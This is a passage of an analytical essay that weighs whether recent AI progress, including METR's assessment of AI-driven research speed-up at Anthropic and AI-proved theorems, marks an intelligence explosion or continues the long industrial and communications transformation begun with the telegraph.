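So an important input slowed at about the time the measured output sped up. A forecast based on chip sales alone would have wrongly predicted a slowdown. Better algorithms, better training data and a larger share of chips devoted to the most useful kinds of training could all explain the difference. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

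Revenue is another output, and the industry's total can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

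| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |

Each company grows at a constant rate, but the total grows faster every year because the faster company becomes a larger part of it. The total's growth rate can never exceed tenfold, so this kind of acceleration ends by itself. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing at its old rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

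### How much of the research AI does

Fast progress would amount to an intelligence explosion only if AI caused it and the gains made further gains easier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. For example, if the rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR called this judgment very uncertain and thought that other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

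Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for acceleration, which its models meet if capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. In its filing for a stock-market listing, the company said it might soon reach that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

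Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the amount of research work. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI does not directly provide more chips or data, that researchers find the easiest ideas first, and that every experiment competes for the same computers. For example, if progress rose with the square root of both research work and computing power, a company with a fixed number of chips would need four times as much research work to progress twice as fast.

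Figures for code output, by contrast, can overstate how much AI speeds up research. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can finish projects at most twice as fast, however much code the AI writes. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to argue that the rise in code output Anthropic has reported implies a much smaller speed-up in research, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

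The work that remains may be the hardest to automate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate takes similar judgment, and if people still have to do it, they limit how fast the research can go.

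### The condition for an explosion

Forethought states the second requirement as a ratio, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI performance developers get from a given amount of computation. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

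In this table, the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

If *r* is 0.5, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. If *r* is 2, the intervals add up to only 41 months and the formula goes to infinity, as in Solomonoff's example, though real software would reach some limit first. (In terms of Jones's idea equation, *r* is λ/(1 − φ), and it exceeds 1 exactly when λ + φ does.)

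Forethought puts *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research. It bases the estimate on how quickly software improved in the past as companies put more effort into it, adjusted for the shortage of computing power and for AI becoming cleverer as well as more numerous. The range includes both slowing progress and a rapid explosion, so the estimate does little to show which would happen.

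Even if *r* is above 1, progress may not accelerate dramatically. With the median *r* of 1.2, ten doublings would take a little over six years instead of ten years. Forethought's expectation of very fast progress depends at least as much on a separate estimate that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Starting at the median speedup, the same ten doublings would take about nine months.

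METR's factor of two isn't enough to determine *r*, because automating part of the research would cause a one-time speed-up in every row of the table. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, a result that depends mostly on that assumption. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as showing no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

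A direct test would hold the number of chips and human researchers constant and see whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last. Companies are unlikely to run this test because they are all buying chips as fast as they can. The next best test is to repeat METR's assessment. If *r* is well above 1 and AI does most of the work, the factor of two should keep rising even if computing power grows no faster.

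### New theorems

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can produce new knowledge. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026. In November, it released solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, the standard method for planning with limited resources. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the shortest route between two corners of a many-sided shape. The proof-checking program Lean accepted the disproof.

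In the same month, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, which limits how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from a smooth formula. Generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it, so a model could not have memorised the answer.

These results show how far AI has come, but they are weak evidence of how fast it is improving. Nearly all open problems are too hard for people, because people have already solved the others. Suppose AI's mathematical ability rises by one point a year and the best mathematicians are at 100. An AI at 99 would solve almost no open problems, but two years later, at 101, it might solve hundreds if many of them are only slightly too hard for people. Discoveries would then increase suddenly even though ability had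 risen steadily, as in Yudkowsky's "linear takeover".

The number of solved problems also depends on how many OpenAI attempted and how much computation it spent on them. To measure the rate of progress, researchers would have to give successive models the same open problems and the same amount of computation. Proofs are unusually easy to check and need no experiments, so progress in other sciences may well be slower.

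### Normal technology or intelligence explosion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case against expecting an explosion. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people and organisations to use them. Inventions can come quickly, but companies have to reorganise their work before they benefit, as factories did with electric motors. Safety rules also rightly slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that AI can't learn many jobs without real-world practice, which takes time. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades.

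They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't expect the effects to be small. In late 2025 they clarified their position in a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research soon automates itself. Both sides agreed that much stronger AI, able to do practically everything people can, would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen soon. When METR published its November tests, Kapoor welcomed the move to more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did badly at them.

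Slow adoption is likely to make change gradual in hospitals and courts, but less so in AI laboratories, where staff build the tools they use, need nobody's permission to adopt them and can check much of the work automatically. If an intelligence explosion is possible at all, its early stages could take place in a few companies while most of the economy carried on as before.

Some evidence suggests that real work is harder for AI than benchmarks indicate. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

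A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the one for internal work would stay about a year and a half behind the extrapolation. Naam's more important finding is that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap was widening. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the gap is still growing after another year, that will be strong evidence that the benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration.

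Researchers who disagree about an intelligence explosion are now closer than their labels suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about whether such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil puts it at around 20. Their predictions for 2027 are much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

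## How the two accounts differ when applied to the same events

People who agree on the facts about AI can still disagree about what kind of event it is. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi consider language models a late stage of the Industrial Revolution, while Altman considers them the start of something new. The table compares the two claims behind this disagreement. It uses Good's intelligence explosion for the singularity claim, which has the most exact condition of Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity".

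| | Continuity claim | Singularity claim (intelligence explosion) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How quickly and cheaply people can send, store and process information | Who does the inventing |
| Unit of measurement | Bits per second, calculations per dollar, years until adoption | Time per doubling of AI's ability, with a fixed number of chips |
| Cause | Each technology helps people to invent and spread the next | Machines design better machines |
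| Boundary | A start, at the telegraph, with no particular end | An end to progress at the speed of human research |
| Predictability afterwards | Fairly good, because the trend continues | Poor, though forecasters may still foresee some outcomes |
| What would refute it | Growth rates that fall for decades, or breaks at different dates with different causes | AI that does all AI research while each improvement takes longer than the one before |

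Researchers can test the continuity claim now because most of the relevant evidence is historical, but they can't properly test the intelligence explosion hypothesis until machines have taken over AI research. Until then, a forecast of an intelligence explosion can be proved wrong only if it gives a date.

### Connecting inventors and replacing them

The telegraph helped inventors by letting them exchange information faster, but this help has a limit. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 of which the inventor spends waiting for letters. Instant messages cut the project to 80 days, so the inventor finishes 25 per cent more projects in the same time. Faster messages can't shorten the project any further. Cheaper messages and larger networks can still bring in ideas from more people, but somebody has to read them, think and reply.

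Jones's idea equation, dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ, leads to a similar conclusion for whole economies. Better communication raises θ, which measures how much a given group of researchers discovers. When φ is below 1 and the number of researchers, S, grows at the rate n, the long-run growth rate of technology, A, is λn/(1 − φ), which does not contain θ. A single improvement in communication therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, though it leaves technology permanently more advanced. Even if θ rose by the same percentage every year, growth would settle at a higher rate rather than keep accelerating.

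Communication might also raise λ by reducing duplicated work, which would have a lasting effect on the growth rate. But λ is 1 when nobody repeats anyone else's work, so if it started at 0.5, perfect coordination could only double the growth rate. The telegraph fell far short of perfect coordination. On 14 February 1876, more than thirty years after Morse's demonstration, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office.

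Machines that invent would add to S, the number of researchers. Better technology would then produce more researchers, and growth could keep rising if discoveries did not get harder too quickly. Kremer's model of early history contains a similar loop. The telegraph could not produce researchers itself, though telegraphy trained a few inventors, including Thomas Edison, who started out as an operator.

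### Singularities in the past

Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argues that the singularity has already happened. In his view it was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion" and presents it as a checklist, ticking off each item:

- Technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it.
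- Human life changed profoundly, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems arose for processing information, communicating and controlling. Shalizi means the self-regulating market and modern bureaucracy.
- Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

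Shalizi offers no measurements, and some of the items are easy to satisfy. The first cities, for example, also transformed daily life and produced bureaucracies that spread. But together the items fit the nineteenth century much better than any earlier one. The telegraph contributed to at least two of them. It carried messages faster than any vehicle, as Carey stresses, and it helped railways and markets control goods from a distance.

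The end date is the weakest part of the argument. Markets and bureaucracies kept expanding after 1918, and by Gordon's figures American output per hour grew fastest between 1920 and 1970. DeLong, who endorses Shalizi's idea, dates the singularity from 1776 to 1914 and adds that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell (2025) drops the end date and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on. Shalizi seems to have moved in the same direction. In *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), the singularity began two centuries ago, and AI is another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution".

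*The Telegraph Was America's First Singularity*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, applies the word "singularity" to a much shorter period. It uses the word in three senses: a point on a curve beyond which a fixed viewer cannot see, which is really a horizon; a black hole; and the moment when AI matches human intelligence and begins to improve itself. America in the 1830s and 1840s fits only the first sense, because people then could not see what was coming.

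Much of the essay's evidence for rapid change predates the telegraph. Steam presses and penny papers raised the circulation of New York's dailies from 18,200 in 1832 to about 60,000 in 1836, or roughly 35 per cent a year. To show how connected the city had become, the essay describes a newspaper from July 1843, full of advertisements for railways, steamships and patent medicines. Morse's telegraph line opened in May 1844. The telegraph seems to have joined a gradual process already under way, which fits the continuity claim rather well.

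Yet the essay overstates the change when it describes the world as "immediately and profoundly different" after Morse's demonstration. Three weeks earlier, the unfinished line had helped bring news of Henry Clay's presidential nomination to Washington an hour and a quarter sooner than the usual methods, which was useful to journalists but hardly a profound change. Stock traders in New York and Philadelphia had already had a private optical telegraph since 1840.

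The essay's best evidence of unpredictability is that editors expected the telegraph to hold the country together. The *New York Herald* thought it would form "a bond of union which nothing could dissever", and a radical editor in Pittsburgh reprinted a prediction that it would guard against disunion better than any government could. Seventeen years later the country was in a civil war. But some forecasts were sound, such as the *Baltimore Patriot*'s prediction that merchants would send encrypted messages and change the key every day. To show that 1844 was a prediction horizon, a historian would need evidence that people had forecast politics better before the telegraph, which the essay doesn't provide.

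The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, in an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, puts the singularity in his mother's lifetime. In his account, the curve of change began 500 years ago with print and the voyages to the Americas, rose slowly until the 1850s, shot up around 1900 and has since begun to flatten into an S. His mother grew up in Kentucky, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city. She lived to hear Caruso on a record, talk by telephone, watch television and fly to New York in three hours. Bisson points out that the city of Evansville is still an hour away, as it was when the family first had a car.

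Bisson regards everything since as refinement, with the iPod already implicit in the wind-up gramophone, and the internet in the telephone and television. That fits travel, where speeds have changed little for decades. But by the same reasoning the telephone was a refinement of the telegraph, as Britain's High Court effectively ruled in 1880, and Bisson's curve would have flattened before it shot up. He also wrote that computers would never tell people anything that people had not told them to say, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 have refuted.

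All three accounts meet the looser definitions of a singularity. Change was fast by earlier standards, many of its results were hard to foresee, and new forms of organisation appeared, from railway companies to organised commodity exchanges. None of the three involves superhuman intelligence. Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies come closest, since they handle more information than any person could, but he writes that they are "not even intelligent". A market can set the price of wheat, for example, but it cannot prove a theorem or design a better market.

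Nineteenth-century engineers used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools, which meets a weak definition of self-improving technology, but people designed each new generation. The industrial era is therefore good evidence that the kind of upheaval von Neumann discussed can happen, but almost no evidence about whether Good's intelligence explosion is possible.

### AI since 2023, as a stage and as a start

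In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues place language models in a series with writing, print and internet search, each of which lets people use information that other people have created. Farrell and Shalizi extend this idea, arguing that large societies are too complicated for anyone to follow in detail, so people rely on "coarse-grainings", their term for summaries that keep only the important details. Examples include prices, census categories and the wheat grades that Chicago's traders used. A language model produces such a summary of an enormous body of text.

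This is probably the best modern version of the continuity claim, because it offers one explanation for both commodity exchanges and chatbots. It is close to Beniger's "rationalization". But the explanation does not begin with the telegraph, since Farrell and Shalizi call bureaucracy ancient, and it does not explain why change should speed up. DeLong, introducing Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls the culture people have built since 3000 BC the real superintelligence and language models its front end, which would place the arrival of superintelligence nearly five thousand years before Morse's telegraph.

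The proofs of 2026 are also a problem for the comparison with print and search, because the models wrote proofs that no library held. Farrell and Shalizi had warned in May that statistical models may handle anything genuinely new badly. Mathematicians build on inherited knowledge too, as a defender of the comparison could point out, but this makes the models look more like mathematicians than like libraries.

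On the other account, AI starts something different because it will take over its own development. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years, or by about 2035. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "We are not there yet".

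In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what "self" refers to in "recursive self-improvement". If it means a company whose staff use AI to build better AI, the process resembles the engineers and their machine tools, but if it means the AI alone, nothing like it has happened before.

The share of code that AI writes does not settle which account describes events better. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems by May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. But compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, have produced nearly all machine code for decades without replacing programmers.

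Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if the company's models are improving twice as fast:

1. A model's ability depends on the amount of computation as well as on better algorithms. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done.
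3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that research has sped up by a factor of about twelve. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which she thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved. In this comparison, people still do the research, and AI helps them as the telegraph did, but on a far larger scale. Cotra notes that AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

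Many observations fit both accounts. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides agreed that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and might still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that it would probably not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, which proved too cautious, at least in mathematics.

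The journalist Derek Thompson relays Narayanan and Kapoor's point that bubbles, lost jobs and early safety failures are normal for a new technology. These events would be just as likely in the early stages of an intelligence explosion, so they don't show which account is right. Even AI that people cannot understand doesn't settle the question. Farrell (2024) argues in *Vico's Singularity* that people have lived for centuries among markets and bureaucracies that nobody fully understands.

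| Observation | AI as the latest stage | AI as the start of a break |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on nearly all existing benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| Bubbles, lost jobs and safety failures | Expected, as with railways | Expected |
| AI solves famous problems that people have chosen | Possible, but hard to describe as access to existing knowledge | Expected |
| AI research still depends on people in 2035 | Expected | Strong evidence against it |
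| AI designs several successors by itself, and the gains shrink | Compatible | Refutes an intelligence explosion |
| AI designs several successors by itself, and the gains do not shrink | Strong evidence against it | Required |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the last row. In the joint statement, they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even then, they expect real-world bottlenecks to prevent superintelligence, so the size of the later gains would matter more than the automation itself.

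### From a long acceleration to a singularity

Kurzweil makes the best-known attempt to join the two claims. As *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts, he starts from a history of exponential technological change and concludes that human life will soon change beyond recognition. For an intelligence explosion to follow from the continuity claim, he would need several more premises:

- The cause of the past acceleration will keep operating.
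- The quantity that has accelerated is the one that matters. Cheaper calculation, for instance, must lead to more intelligence.
- Machines will take over the work of invention.
- Their improvements will make further improvements come faster, even though the remaining problems are harder.
- No shortage of chips, data or time will stop the process early.

The history of communication gives some support to the first of these and very little to the others. It contains no case of machines taking over invention, so it cannot show how quickly machines would improve one another.

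Historians can't tell from the past pace of technology whether to expect an explosion, as two imaginary worlds show. Once machines take over AI research, the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the first world, technology has grown at a steady 2 per cent a year since 1837, but *r* is 2, so each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last and an explosion follows. In the second, technology has accelerated since 1837, but there is no explosion because *r* is only 0.5 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

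The disagreement therefore depends mainly on the returns to research after automation. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, each improvement would now trigger only 0.1 to 0.2 further improvements on average, for a total of about 1.1 to 1.25 including the first. Naam also argues that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. That argument looks weaker after METR's findings about Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, although those findings may reflect a one-time speed-up.

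Even if returns are strong, the time needed to train new systems could hold progress back, a possibility Eth and Davidson (2025) consider in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. If each training run takes three months and has to finish before the next begins, a company can train only four generations a year, however capable they are. To go faster, the AI would have to shorten the training or improve itself between runs.

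The claims can be joined in a more modest way. The long development of communication and computing produced the chips, networks and digital text that companies use to train AI. An intelligence explosion could start from these, which would make the telegraph one of its distant causes. This account requires only that technology accumulated, not that it accelerated, and it gives no date for the explosion. By Griesemer's standard, it also describes two periods, because machines replace people as the inventors in the second.

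Farrell's Slow Singularity needs no extra premises, because it treats the long transformation and the singularity as the same thing, but "singularity" then no longer means a point or a short period. If the process began with the steam engine and has no end date, a sudden intelligence explosion in 2027 and another century of 2 per cent growth could both count as its next stage.
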